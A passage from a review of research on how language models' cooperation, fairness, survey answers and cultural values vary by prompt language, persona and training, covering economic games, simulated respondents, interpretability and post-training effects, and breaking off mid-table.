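The human games with strangers do not support their hypothesis, because Japanese participants gave less than Americans. But the five fishers know each other's names, see each other's catches and talk every month, which is the kind of mutual observation that Yamagishi thought sustains cooperation in Japan. A good test would compare the models with Japanese and American groups managing a shared resource, both with and without it. Curvo and colleagues had no human players, so their study cannot show whether the small model gap is correct.

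### How language compares with other influences

In the fishing game, adding one sentence to the prompt had a much larger effect than using Japanese. When the added sentence described what would happen if everyone took more than the sustainable amount, GPT-4o-mini survived for 12 months instead of one. It also lasted 12 months when the researchers replaced the fish with household rubbish that the players had to remove, although the mathematics was the same.

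Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested 12 downloadable models in games that included a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. Reversing the order of the two options, another change in presentation, lowered one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points. The table lists this result alongside the effects in the study by Han and colleagues.

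| What changed | Difference in cooperation |
|---|---|
| Language of the prompt | 10 to 34 points, depending on the model |
| Scale of the payoffs | 8 to 64 points, depending on the model |
| Model | 34 points between the averages for Claude and Gemini |
| Cooperative or selfish persona | 1 to 73 points, depending on the model |
| Order of the two options | 58 points in one of 12 models |

These numbers are only roughly comparable, since the highest and lowest of ten scales will tend to be further apart than the highest and lowest of five languages. Still, the effect of language is about the size of the difference between two companies' models, and smaller than the effect that a change of persona or layout can have. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), in which models played copies of themselves, models from other companies and fixed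 strategies, also reports that cooperation differs between companies and between generations of models.

The largest persona effect was opposite to the one intended, with Qwen cooperating 7% of the time when the prompt called it cooperative and 80% when it was called selfish. Han and colleagues think the game's story is the most likely reason, because a "cooperative" suspect may be one who talks to the police. Claude and Gemini followed the persona as intended at most payoff scales, but at the two smallest scales they cooperated more when given the selfish persona.

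Yuxuan Li and Hirokazu Shirado (2025) and David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) found that models which reason step by step before answering often cooperate less in public goods games than models which answer directly. A reasoning model is more likely to work out that keeping the money earns more. This limits what we can learn from the language studies about newer models. Han and colleagues, for example, used the non-reasoning version of Grok, and none of the language studies tested the same model with and without reasoning. Reasoning could reduce the differences between languages if it makes a model follow the payoffs more closely, or leave them unchanged if the model misreads the prompt from the start.

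Bin Tareaf's results suggest that models not trained to reason often do not follow the payoffs closely. He changed the ultimatum game so that a player who refused an offer received 40 points, which made it sensible to refuse anything lower. Only one of the 12 models, the only one trained to reason, correctly set the lowest offer it would accept. Others changed their minimum in the wrong direction or never had a clear one. In the ordinary game, these models may have reproduced well-known results of human experiments instead of responding to the rules.

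### Models that split money equally

A model could treat languages alike because it has one strong habit in all of them, possibly splitting money equally. *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve working paper, studied downloadable models from Mistral, Microsoft, Google, Meta and the Allen Institute for AI. Most of them gave away close to half in games like the dictator game, where the other player has no say. In the pooled human experiments that Bin Tareaf uses for comparison, people give 28% on average in the dictator game, and none of his 12 models matched people's giving.

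Cook and colleagues measured this habit with a formula that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published in 1999. It assumes that people value their own money but dislike being behind others, and also dislike being ahead. In the dictator game, only the dislike of being ahead matters as long as a player gives no more than half. A player who gives away *g* dollars out of 10 keeps 10 − *g* and is ahead by 10 − 2*g*. If each dollar of lead takes away β dollars' worth of satisfaction, the result is worth:

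(10 − *g*) − β(10 − 2*g*) = 10 − 10β + (2β − 1)*g*

A player with β above 0.5 becomes more satisfied with every dollar given away until the shares are equal, while a player with β below 0.5 keeps everything. Cook and colleagues estimated that the models dislike unequal outcomes more than people typically do in experiments. Post-training may be the reason, since a fair split is an easy way to win people's approval.

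The models' tendency to share money is not very robust. When Cook and colleagues presented the same decision as a currency exchange instead of dividing money with someone, the models kept more for themselves. Giving the models personas had a weaker effect than changing the framing.

The ultimatum game does not show a general preference for equal splits. In a University of Chicago working paper, *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* (2026), Araujo and Uhlig asked six models to propose how to split sums of $10 to $10,000. People usually offer 40% to 50% of the total.

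| Model | Average offer |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled (32B) | 33% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% |
| Mistral 7B | 62% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% |

Only Llama 3.3's average offer was similar to people's, but that average was misleading because it combined very different offers. With $10 to divide, the model gave nearly everything away when it played for itself against another AI system, but advised a human user to offer an AI system only about 10%. Most of the models' offers varied little when Araujo and Uhlig repeated the same question.

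A model that splits money equally in every language can misrepresent cultural differences, even though it may appear to average them. Suppose that people in two countries give 25% and 31% in the dictator game, while a model gives 50% in both languages. The model shows no difference between the languages, and its 50% is well above what either group gives. In the ultimatum game, 50% is an ordinary human offer, so a model with the same habit could appear to match people in many countries. A model that always gives half also misses the variation among people, since the human average of 28% in the dictator game includes people who keep everything as well as people who give half.

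Models' cooperation levels also differ from people's in other games. In Bin Tareaf's public goods game, eight of 11 models made first contributions close to people's, but no model matched people by the last rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma, no model's cooperation rate fell within the range found in human studies. It is therefore risky to judge a model only by the gap in its cooperation between two languages, or only by its first move.

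Unlike the studies by Cook and colleagues and by Araujo and Uhlig, *The Language of Bargaining* (2026) set out to compare languages. It used an ultimatum game with negotiation in English, Hindi, Punjabi and Gujarati. With one version of the prompt, the first player's earnings did not differ reliably between any two languages. The second player's earnings in Gujarati differed from those in English and Hindi. The human studies of the ultimatum game described earlier do not separate speakers of these languages, so they cannot show whether people differ in the same way.

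## Models asked to answer as people from particular countries

The country personas in the value surveys gave a model only a nationality. Researchers can also describe a particular person by age, sex, region and country, and have the model answer survey questions as that person. If they describe someone who took the real survey, they can compare the model's answers with that person's own. Unlike a comparison of national averages, this shows whether a model can distinguish between people in the same country, and whether its simulated people disagree with one another as much as real people do.

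### Two early tests that named only a country

In August 2023, Niszczota, Janczak and Misiak had GPT-4 complete a short personality questionnaire 1,000 times in English as an adult from the United States and 1,000 times in Korean as an adult from South Korea (*Large language models can replicate cross-cultural differences in personality*, 2025). The questionnaire measures five traits with two questions each. In earlier studies, Koreans had scored lower than Americans on all five traits, and GPT-4's simulated Koreans also scored lower than its simulated Americans on all five.

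| Trait | Gap among people (points) | Gap in GPT-4 (points) | *d* among people | *d* in GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.15 | 0.34 |
| Agreeableness | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.88 |
| Conscientiousness | 1.38 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 1.10 |
| Emotional stability | 1.30 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Openness | 2.30 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.59 |

GPT-4 exaggerated four of the five differences between Americans and Koreans as measured by Cohen's *d*, but understated four of the five in raw points. The measures disagree because Cohen's *d* divides each difference by the standard deviation, and the simulated people varied less than real people. Their standard deviations were 0.7 to 1.6 points, compared with 2.1 to 2.9 for real people, even though the researchers used the most random temperature setting. Dividing GPT-4's gap in agreeableness by the human standard deviation gives a *d* of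 about 0.34, below the human figure. The simulated averages were also too high, by 1.1 points for Americans and 1.7 for Koreans.

GPT-4 also answered as an American in Korean and as a Korean in English, which separates the effect of nationality from that of language. Switching to the Korean questionnaire lowered the conscientiousness score by 0.86, compared with 0.14 for switching to a Korean persona. On openness, the persona mattered more than the language. The Korean questionnaire is an adaptation of the English one, so differences in wording may explain part of the language effect.

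A second early study, Luo, Du and Qiu's *On the Cultural Sensitivity of Large Language Models*, is closer to self-construal. It gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a shortened Twenty Statements Test, asking them to imagine being someone from each of 73 countries and write ten statements beginning "I am". The more individualist a country was on Hofstede's index, the fewer of GPT-4's statements mentioned roles, relationships or groups. The correlation was −0.37 when GPT-4 coded the statements and −0.52 when people did.

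The direction agrees with the theory of the two selves, but Luo and colleagues had only the index for comparison, not statements from people in the 73 countries. Many of the model's statements also read like a travel guide. The simulated Swiss person was punctual and loved mountains, cheese, chocolate and yodelling, and the Australian often had Vegemite sandwiches for breakfast. Real Swiss people would have little reason to mention cheese when describing themselves. GPT-3.5's lists varied so little within each country that the researchers collected only five per country from GPT-4. However, a temperature of 0.1 would have reduced the variation anyway.

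### The virtual Global Preference Survey

*Large Language Models as Synthetic Respondents for Economic Preferences*, a February 2026 preprint, applies the one-to-one design to the Global Preference Survey, which people in 76 countries answered in 2012. Chen, Wang, Wang and Bhatia have since published what appears to be the final version in *Nature Human Behaviour*, and in its title they call the simulated answers "weak proxies" for human preferences.

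For each of about 70,000 respondents in 74 countries, the researchers wrote a prompt that gave the person's age, gender, region, country and self-rated maths ability. They used Google's software to translate the prompts into each country's most common interview language, and stated sums of money in the local currency. They sent each question separately so that earlier answers could not influence later ones. They tested seven models between August 2024 and October 2025, and ran the survey a second time on one of them, GPT-4o mini, entirely in English, for a total of eight set-ups.

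Within each country, the researchers correlated the model's answers with those of the people it was simulating. The table shows the percentage of countries with a positive correlation. Random answers would give about 50%.

| Set-up | Altruism | Positive reciprocity | Negative reciprocity | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 89 | 82 | 82 | 85 |
| GPT-4o mini | 92 | 88 | 88 | 84 |
| GPT-4o mini, English only | 96 | 82 | 99 | 36 |
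| GPT-4o | 91 | 89 | 86 | 22 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 95 | 95 | 97 | 76 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 96 | 86 | 77 | 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93 | 62 | 66 | 24 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 89 | 81 | 86 | 54 |
| Average | 93 | 83 | 85 | 51 |

The correlations were positive but very weak. When a model scored one person a point higher than another, the real difference averaged only 0.08 points for altruism and 0.03 points for trust.

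Most of the agreement between simulated and real scores came from age, gender and maths ability. Across all six preferences in the survey, which include patience and willingness to take risks, controlling for these three traits reduced the link from 0.090 to 0.020, while controlling for country left it almost unchanged at 0.092. Information about people's countries therefore contributed very little to the models' limited success at simulating individuals.

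The published results also suggest why the models did poorly on trust. In the real survey, people who rated themselves better at maths were slightly more trusting. The four set-ups with the lowest figures for trust portrayed such people as less trusting, while the three with the highest figures portrayed them as more trusting. DeepSeek-V3, in between, showed no reliable link. A single mistaken association, perhaps that clever people are sceptical, could therefore account for much of the failure.

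The models also exaggerated differences between men and women. Women were slightly more altruistic than men in the real survey, by 0.10 on a standardised scale, but the gap was 0.42 in GPT-4o's answers and 0.45 in Gemini 2.0 Flash's. If the researchers standardised the models' scores by the models' own narrow spread, part of this exaggeration comes from dividing by a small number, as with the large *d* values in the personality experiment.

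### How well the national averages matched

The models matched people less well on differences between countries than on differences between individuals. The researchers split the countries into a high and a low half on each of 15 measures of culture, including Hofstede's individualism score, and checked whether the models showed the same difference between the halves as people did, or no difference where people showed none. The models did so in 50% of cases, compared with 77% for differences by gender, age and maths ability. When only the direction of the difference counted, the models were right in 58% of the cultural comparisons, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

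Seven of the eight set-ups matched people on how altruism differs between more and less individualist countries. Five matched them on positive reciprocity, two on negative reciprocity, and none on trust.

The World Values Survey also measures trust, which provides a separate check on the models' answers. National trust averages from the real Global Preference Survey correlate with this measure at 0.51, while the models' averages correlate with it at between 0.00 (GPT-4o) and 0.29 (GPT-3.5 Turbo). Chance differences between the simulated people cannot explain the models' lower correlations, because the researchers got nearly the same national averages from two random halves of each country's simulated respondents.

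People in countries with closer family ties reported somewhat more altruism (a correlation of 0.27), but six of the eight set-ups exaggerated this link, with the correlation reaching 0.57 in GPT-4o. A common belief that family-centred societies are generous could explain the exaggeration. Of 35 published findings about differences between countries, GPT-4o reproduced 13, more than any other set-up, while GPT-4o mini reproduced only one in the local languages.

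The models' answers matched those of individuals slightly better in richer countries. A country with ten times the income per person had a correlation about 0.02 higher. The number of internet users in a country did not clearly predict how well the models simulated its people.

Simulated national averages have been more accurate for other survey questions. *Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) cites a study by C. Wang, based on the European Social Survey, in which adding the country to the persona raised the typical correlation between simulated and real national averages from −0.03 to 0.52. The match with individuals was negligible with or without the country. Text about European countries may describe their politics and religion in detail but rarely mention how willing people are to return a favour, which could explain why Wang's averages were more accurate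 than those in the virtual survey.

### The right average with the wrong people

A model can give the correct national average and still misrepresent the people in that country. The following example is invented. Half the people in a country rate their trust as 2 out of 10 and the other half as 8, and women and men are equally likely to give either answer. The national average is 5 and the standard deviation is 3. Three simulated populations could match that average:

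| Simulated answers | Average | Standard deviation | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone answers 5 | 5 | 0 | Nobody disagrees |
| A random half answer 2, the rest 8 | 5 | 3 | The answers do not fit the individuals |
| All men answer 2, all women 8 | 5 | 3 | Men and women differ by 6 points instead of 0 |

A stereotype about the whole nation produces something like the first population, because every simulated person gives a typical citizen's answer. A stereotype about groups within the nation produces the third population, whose overall average and spread are both correct. Researchers would therefore find the error only by comparing men with women, or each simulated person with their real counterpart.

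Countries account for only 12.3% of the human variation in altruism, so even exact national averages would predict individuals' answers poorly. A model that gave everyone their country's true average would match every country exactly, but its answers would correlate with individuals' answers at only about 0.35, the square root of 0.123. A weak correlation with individuals' answers therefore partly reflects how little a short description reveals about a person, rather than a flaw in the model.

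It is fairer to judge the models against a statistical formula that predicts people's answers from the same description. Suchecki and Florès did this in October 2026 with 14,000 respondents to the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini 31 facts about each person, including ratings of 21 personal values, and asked 15 questions about matters such as trust, obedience and immigration. All the prompts were in English. The predictions of a formula fitted to the survey data correlated with people's answers at 0.44, compared with 0.28 for Gemini's answers and 0.26 for GPT-5-mini's. The models' answers correlated more strongly with the formula's predictions, at 0.59 and 0.55, because the models gave roughly the answers that a typical person with each description would give.

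The description accounted for 19% of the variation in people's answers, but 70% in Gemini's and 73% in GPT-5-mini's. Gemini's answers varied almost as much as people's overall (87% of the human variance), so comparing total variance alone would have revealed little wrong. But most of Gemini's variation was between descriptions, as in the third invented population, and its answers for the same description varied much less than those of people who shared that description. GPT-5-mini's answers also varied too little overall (61% of the human variance).

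When Suchecki and Florès put the same questions to GPT-5-mini three times, the repetition added variation equal to only 12% of the human variation that the description leaves unexplained. A longer description may not help much either. In a large study by Peng and colleagues that they cite, models given a person's answers to more than 500 questions scored 0.748 for accuracy, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.746 for models given only demographic details.

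The virtual Global Preference Survey shows a similar loss of variety with shorter descriptions. Within countries, the models produced about a tenth as many different altruism scores as people did, and DeepSeek-V3 gave every simulated person in Botswana the same score. These counts exaggerate the contrast somewhat, because the human scores combine several questions and include estimates for missing answers. Trust allows a cleaner comparison because it rests on one question with 11 possible answers. The most varied model used only about seven of them in a typical country.

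Gonzalez-Bonorino, Biriukova and Capra (2026), in *Synthetic Cultural Agents from Aggregate Anchors*, show that a model can rank countries using little information. They trained a separate version of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, for each of 16 countries. The only information about each country used in training was whether its people scored above or below the world average on each of the six preferences. The United States is above average on all six and Mexico is below, so the Mexican version learned from the same 658 scenarios as the American one, with every preferred answer reversed.

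Gonzalez-Bonorino and colleagues then gave the versions trust questions from the World Values Survey without naming a country. Every version for a high-trust country scored above every version for a low-trust one, and the ranking correlated at 0.74 with the Global Preference Survey's. But they could not establish that the scores matched how people in those countries had answered the same questions. The training had supplied one plus or minus sign per preference, which gave no information about how people within a country disagree.

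### Whether the local language makes the answers more accurate

GPT-4o mini is the only model in the virtual survey that answered in both English and the local languages. Its English answers correlated positively with individuals' answers in more countries for altruism and negative reciprocity, but in fewer for positive reciprocity. The largest difference was in trust, where correlations were positive in 84% of countries when the model answered in the local languages and 36% when it answered in English. At the national level, its English answers reproduced seven of the 35 published findings, compared with one for its local-language answers.

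These differences may have little to do with language. The researchers ran the local-language version in August 2024 and the English one about eight months later. The local-language run also had a programming error that rejected every self-rating of 0 and repeated the question until the model gave another number. The trust measure depends on a single self-rating, so the error could have affected it directly.

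Song, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, compared two languages with the same personas. They gave GPT-4o and o1-mini the age, gender, education, income and city of real survey respondents, and had them choose between lotteries. From the choices they estimated a number *r*, using a formula for how satisfying a person finds an amount of money *x*:

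satisfaction = *x*^(1 − *r*) ÷ (1 − *r*)

If *r* is 0, the person cares only about the average payout. The higher *r* is, the more the person will give up for certainty.

| City | People | GPT-4o, English | GPT-4o, Chinese | o1-mini, English | o1-mini, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | 0.77 | 1.62 | 1.65 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Nanjing | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.95 | 0.23 | 0.25 |

Chinese prompts moved the estimate further from the human estimate in all four comparisons, but only GPT-4o's result for Nanjing changed much. One Nanjing lottery offered an even chance of 3.85 or 0.10. According to the formula, a typical human respondent would value it the same as a certain 1.82, while GPT-4o's simulated respondents would value it at 1.51 when prompted in English and 0.67 when prompted in Chinese.

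Song and colleagues suggest that models trained mostly on English miss cultural cues in Chinese, but that would not explain why o1-mini's Nanjing estimate barely changed. Their result also conflicts with *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025), which reports that using the questionnaire's own language brought models' answers to the World Values Survey closer to people's. The two studies used different tasks, and a model trained on Chinese text may have learned far more about opinions on family and politics than about how much risk people in Nanjing take in a lottery.

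## Evidence from training data and model internals

Changing the prompt language brought some models' answers closer to those of the local population, moved others further away and left many almost unchanged. At least five causes could explain these results, and they would produce different patterns.

| Possible cause | How it would work | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Amount and content of text | The model learns local habits from what people write in each language | Human-like gaps in languages with plenty of local text, and answers borrowed from English in the rest |
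| Translated text | Pages translated from English carry American or British assumptions | English-like answers even in languages with plenty of text |
| Shared concepts | The model handles meaning in the same way in every language | Similar answers everywhere, closest to those in the main training language |
| Post-training | Developers reward the same kind of answer in every language | Gaps in the original text predictor that shrink in the assistant |
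| Wording of the test | Translations, answer order or format differ | Gaps that change with a new translation and do not follow human differences |

The causes can act together, and researchers cannot separate them by asking a finished model the same question in two languages. So they have also studied the training text, the calculations inside models, and models before and after post-training.

### How much text each language has

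*Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) reports that the training text for Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, was 89.70% English, 0.17% German and 0.13% Chinese. The training text had two trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), so the Chinese part still came to 2.6 billion, but there were about 690 English tokens for every Chinese one.

Newer open collections offer far more text in other languages. *FineWeb2* (2025) covers only languages other than English:

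| Language | Documents | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Russian | 699 million | 589 billion |
| Mandarin Chinese | 636 million | 544 billion |
| German | 496 million | 262 billion |
| Spanish | 441 million | 262 billion |
| Japanese | 400 million | 331 billion |
| Vietnamese | 61 million | 51 billion |

A developer who used all of it would have roughly 200 times as much Chinese text as Llama 2's training data contained. Smaller languages still have much less text. In *HPLT 3.0* (2025), another open collection, some European languages have only about a billion tokens, while others have hundreds of billions.

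The amount of training text in a language cannot by itself explain the models' survey answers. Chinese is among the languages with the most training text, yet models from the Chinese company DeepSeek gave answers closer to American survey results than to Chinese ones.

Text in a language is also not a representative sample of its speakers. A web collection contains whatever people and companies have published, so one person who posts every day can contribute more text than a village, and online shops and newspapers contribute even more. Language labels also don't identify the country, so the 441 million Spanish documents mix pages from Spain, Mexico and Argentina.

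Translation also makes it harder to tell which culture a web text came from. OBDILCI, an observatory of languages on the internet, estimates in *WWW State of Multilingualism* (2026) that 15% of websites are multilingual, with five languages on average. A hundred websites would therefore have 85 + 15 × 5 = 160 language versions, and 75 of these, almost half, would belong to multilingual sites. The same calculation for the million most visited sites gives nearly four fifths. Many of these versions are probably translations of one another. English is a likely source language, since W3Techs (2026) finds it on 49.7% of websites whose language is known, followed by Spanish on 6.1%. However, neither source records which version came first.

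### Reading a model's intermediate states

A language model processes a prompt in a series of layers. It turns each token into a long list of numbers (8,192 in the largest Llama 2 model), and each layer adjusts those numbers, also using the lists for earlier tokens. After the last layer, a final calculation converts the list for the latest token into a probability for every token the model can write. Because the list stays the same length, researchers can run that calculation early, for instance after layer 50 of 80, to see which token would have come out at that point, a method called the logit lens.

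Wendler and colleagues applied it to Llama 2, using prompts with only one correct next word. In one task, the prompt gave four French words with their Chinese translations and then a fifth, such as *fleur* (flower), without its translation. For the first 40 layers of the largest model, the probabilities were spread almost evenly over the whole vocabulary. From layer 41 to layer 70, the English word "flower" was more probable than the Chinese word, although the task involved only French and Chinese. The Chinese word overtook it in the last ten layers.

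Wendler and colleagues suggest that Llama 2's middle layers work with concepts, and that these concepts lie closer to English words than to Chinese ones because the model saw so much English. They prefer this to the apparent explanation, that the model translates everything into English, works out the answer and translates it back, because only a small part of each list of numbers affected the choice of the next word in those layers. The rest can hold information about the context and the target language, which the logit lens does not detect. The tests used single words with one right answer, so they cannot show whether the model's values are also closer to those of English speakers.

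Jack Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic looked for concepts inside a language model and published their work on the company's Transformer Circuits Thread. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and broke its internal activity down into features, which are patterns that become active when the text involves a particular idea, such as size or opposites. Of 27 features in the parts of the calculation that looked multilingual, 20 were active in all three languages, though only 10 were influential enough to appear in the simplified diagrams of the calculation for all three.

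When the researchers replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym of "small" in whichever language the question used. Replacing the features that track the prompt's language changed the language of the answer but not its meaning. The synonym edit worked only at several times the features' normal strength, which suggests that these features capture only part of the process. The shared features for "large" also often acted more directly on English words than on French or Chinese ones, giving English an advantage.

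Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, tested whether models share concepts across languages only because English dominates their training. They trained small models on five languages, with English's share of the text ranging from 20% to 90%, and one model on equal parts French, German, Arabic and Chinese. In the 12-layer models, features in the middle layers were active across languages, while those near the beginning and end were more specific to one language. The model trained without English had the same pattern.

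Sharing therefore does not require English, but the lean towards English seems to depend on the training text. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025) cites work finding that two Japanese models, Swallow and LLM-jp, default internally to their main training language instead of English. In *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026), two Qwen models solved maths problems at least as well reasoning in Chinese as in English. Findings about Llama 2 may therefore apply poorly to models trained on much more Chinese or Japanese.

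### Why shared concepts can still produce different answers

A model that uses the same concepts in every language can still give different advice in different languages, because information about the language can also affect which answer it chooses. Suppose a model has to recommend either correcting a colleague during a meeting or waiting until lunch. It scores each option, and the odds of choosing one over the other are *e* (about 2.72) raised to the difference between their scores. If the shared concepts give both options the same score, the model recommends each one half the time. If features linked to Japanese text then add 1 to the score for waiting, the odds become 2.72 to 1 and the model recommends waiting 73% of the time.

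*Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) compared Qwen3-8B's internal states when it reasoned in 15 languages. The states for different languages tended to occupy separate regions even in the middle layers, so the model does keep language-specific information there. The languages may still share features, because two states can have one part in common and differ in another. *When Language Shapes Thought* (2025) found that GPT and Gemini answered factual questions more accurately in the original language than in English translation, so the language of a question can also affect what a model retrieves.

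Lindsey and colleagues could change the language of a model's answer without changing its meaning because the opposite of small is large in every society. A more informative test for culture would be to swap the language features while a model answers a question about family duty and check whether its advice changes along with the language.

### The same model before and after post-training

With some open models, researchers can test the original text predictor as well as the finished assistant. Ziaei (2026) did this in *The Limits of Simulated Societies* with Llama 3.1 70B and three successive versions of Tulu 3, an assistant built from it. The models received short descriptions of World Values Survey respondents from 12 countries and predicted their answers to six questions. In the table, spread is the standard deviation of the predictions divided by that of the respondents' answers, so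 1 means the predictions vary as much as the answers.

| Stage | Correct predictions | Spread, all countries | Spread, five Western countries | Spread, seven other countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text predictor | 50.3% | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| After training on example answers | 51.2% | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| After training on preferred answers | 49.7% | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| After reinforcement learning | 50.6% | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.45 |

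Training on example answers halved the spread, and the later stages did not restore it. Some of what disappeared was probably noise, since the text predictor's answers varied more than people's and had a larger average error. A spread below 1 is also expected when a model gives only its single best guess for each person. Ziaei estimates that a perfect guesser with the same descriptions would have a spread of about 0.31. But neither point explains why the spread fell so much more for non-Western countries than for Western ones. This difference was much smaller in the Qwen model that Ziaei tested.

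On one question, whether a man can be justified in beating his wife, GPT-4o's answers did not vary within any country, while Kenyans' answers averaged 3.44 on a scale where 1 means never. Developers have good reason to want an assistant that condemns such violence, but consistently condemning it makes the model a poor simulator of Kenyan respondents. Ziaei used only English prompts, so the study cannot show whether post-training narrows the gap between languages.

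Even with less variety, models can end up with different values depending on their training data. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained the same text predictors separately on two popular English collections of example answers, then had GPT-4o judge whether the resulting models supported, opposed or stayed neutral on topics such as immigration. In Llama 3 3B, training on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38, mostly within the first tenth of training. Training on Alpaca, a collection of machine-written instructions and answers, barely changed that probability but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15.

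Further training on preferred answers usually changed these positions less, though one method raised the probability of support on climate change by 0.27. Bhatia and colleagues attribute the small effects to the training data, where the preferred and rejected answers usually expressed nearly the same values.

The choice of example answers matters a great deal, and some languages contribute very few. *Apertus* (2025), which describes an open multilingual model, lists about 4.2 million post-training examples. More than a third are in its multilingual category, but the African-language set has only 7,339, less than 0.2% of the total.

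Post-training also moved models in different directions on a question close to self-construal, whether personal preference or cultural norms should take priority when they conflict. *Whose Norms?* (2026) found that Llama and, to a lesser degree, Qwen shifted towards putting personal preference first, while DeepSeek and Mistral shifted towards following the norm. These results are inconsistent with a uniform push towards independence.

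Questionnaires may not reliably measure how a model's values change when a text predictor is trained into an assistant. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) compared text predictors with their assistant versions and found that shifts in questionnaire scores did not consistently match shifts on another measure of the same values.

Evidence on agreement between languages is scarcer. *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency* (2026) used reinforcement learning to make models' answers to knowledge questions more consistent between English and Chinese. Consistency rose from 68.9% to 72.3% in a Qwen model and from 70.9% to 71.8% in a Gemma model. These gains are small for training designed to produce agreement, although the training may affect opinions differently from factual answers. The paper warns that enforcing consistency too strictly could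 erase legitimate cultural differences.

### Training models to change their cultural answers

Researchers can test post-training as a cause more directly by giving a model one-sided training. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, start from a standard result about training that rewards preferred answers while keeping a model close to its original state:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × *e*^(β × reward)

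The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and β is higher when training optimizes more strongly for the reward. Strong training can turn a slight preference among raters into almost the same answer every time. Suppose an individualist and a collectivist answer each start at 50%, and the individualist answer's reward is 0.2 higher because a slight majority of raters prefer it. Its probability becomes 55% if β is 1, 88% if β is 10, and over 99.99% if β is 50.

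They then trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 on everyday dilemmas with two reasonable answers, such as an individualist and a collectivist one. Each copy of a model learned to favour one side of one of Hofstede's six dimensions. On average across both sides of all six dimensions, the models soon chose the trained side on nearly all new questions, including those about work and family, which the training had left out. With more training, they more often stuck to that side even when the prompt told them to answer according to the other.

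The models also lost the ability to identify which answer matched the opposing view, so in most cases it was not that they identified the right answer but did not output it. But after brief training on identifying the answers for both sides, Llama rose from near zero to over 90% on both recognising and following the requested view, while largely keeping its trained default. This quick recovery suggests that the knowledge was still in the model but hard to access. One-sided post-training can therefore produce both a single cultural default and a weak response to instructions, the pattern some models showed with country personas. The experiment does not show that commercial models acquired their defaults this way, since developers combine many goals in post-training.

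Dierking and colleagues also propose a remedy, in which developers choose a target mix of views and training penalises departures from it. In theory, each view's share becomes proportional to:

(share under ordinary training)^(1 − α) × (target share)^α

α ranges from 0 to 1, with higher values meaning a stronger penalty. If ordinary training leaves a view with a 5% share and the target is an even split between two views, an α of 0.5 raises that share to about 19%. In two preliminary tests, the method moved a small Llama model's answers closer to the target on one cultural dimension while rewarding one side of another dimension.

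Training on data from real populations has had mixed results. When Ziaei trained Tulu 3 on 100,000 World Values Survey answers, its accuracy on new questions rose from 49.7% to 57.9%, but the spread of its answers fell from 0.64 to 0.50, and to 0.11 for Nigeria. Making the model's choices more random hardly changed the spread. *PLURAL* (2026) trained versions of a model on preferences from individual countries. The versions moved in the right directions but differed from one another less than the countries did. Since the training data contained the larger differences, *PLURAL* attributes much of the lost variation to the training method. More local data may therefore not be enough if the training method favours the most typical answer.

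Shen, Cai and colleagues (*CALM*, 2026) changed the model's structure instead. They added components that separate the task from cultural cues such as honorifics and indirectness, sort those cues by culture, and revise answers that do not fit. They report better results than earlier methods on several tests of cultural knowledge and sensitivity. Because the model was enlarged and retrained, these results do not show whether the original lacked the cultural knowledge or had it and failed to use it.

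## Cultural differences in writing produced with models

People are more likely to ask a chatbot what to say to a relative, or to have it finish an email, than to ask it to rate statements about harmony. In late 2025, about one in five Singapore residents sought personal advice from chatbots, according to a survey described in *One in five Singaporean seek personal advice from AI chatbots* (Ngo, 2026). Studies of advice and writing tasks can show whether a difference in questionnaire scores also appears in the responses users receive.

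The results are harder to interpret than ratings. Suppose a model drafts a Japanese email asking a manager for leave, and the draft apologises twice. The model may be more deferential in Japanese, the user may have mentioned that the manager is strict, or Japanese writers may routinely apologise in such emails, whatever they think of their managers. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to keep the content of the request the same, vary the language of the prompt and the language of the email independently, and collect emails from people given the same request. None of the main studies does all of this. The same problem affects the advertising slogans that Lu and colleagues tested, since the family slogan may simply suit Chinese customers.

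### Advice on conflicts in several languages

Won and Hu (2026), in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, come closest to separating them. They took 600 questions about work, friends, relationships and family from an English-language advice forum and machine-translated them into 12 languages. Eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, wrote advice on each question. In a separate test, the models chose one of three actions: confrontation (raising the issue directly with the other person or an authority figure), redirection (such as reframing the issue or finding a mediator) or disengagement.

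The table shows the percentage of choices that were confrontation. For the original English questions, it was 34.1%.

| Languages | Question translated back into English | Question in the language, answer in English | Question and answer in the language | English question, "native speaker" persona |
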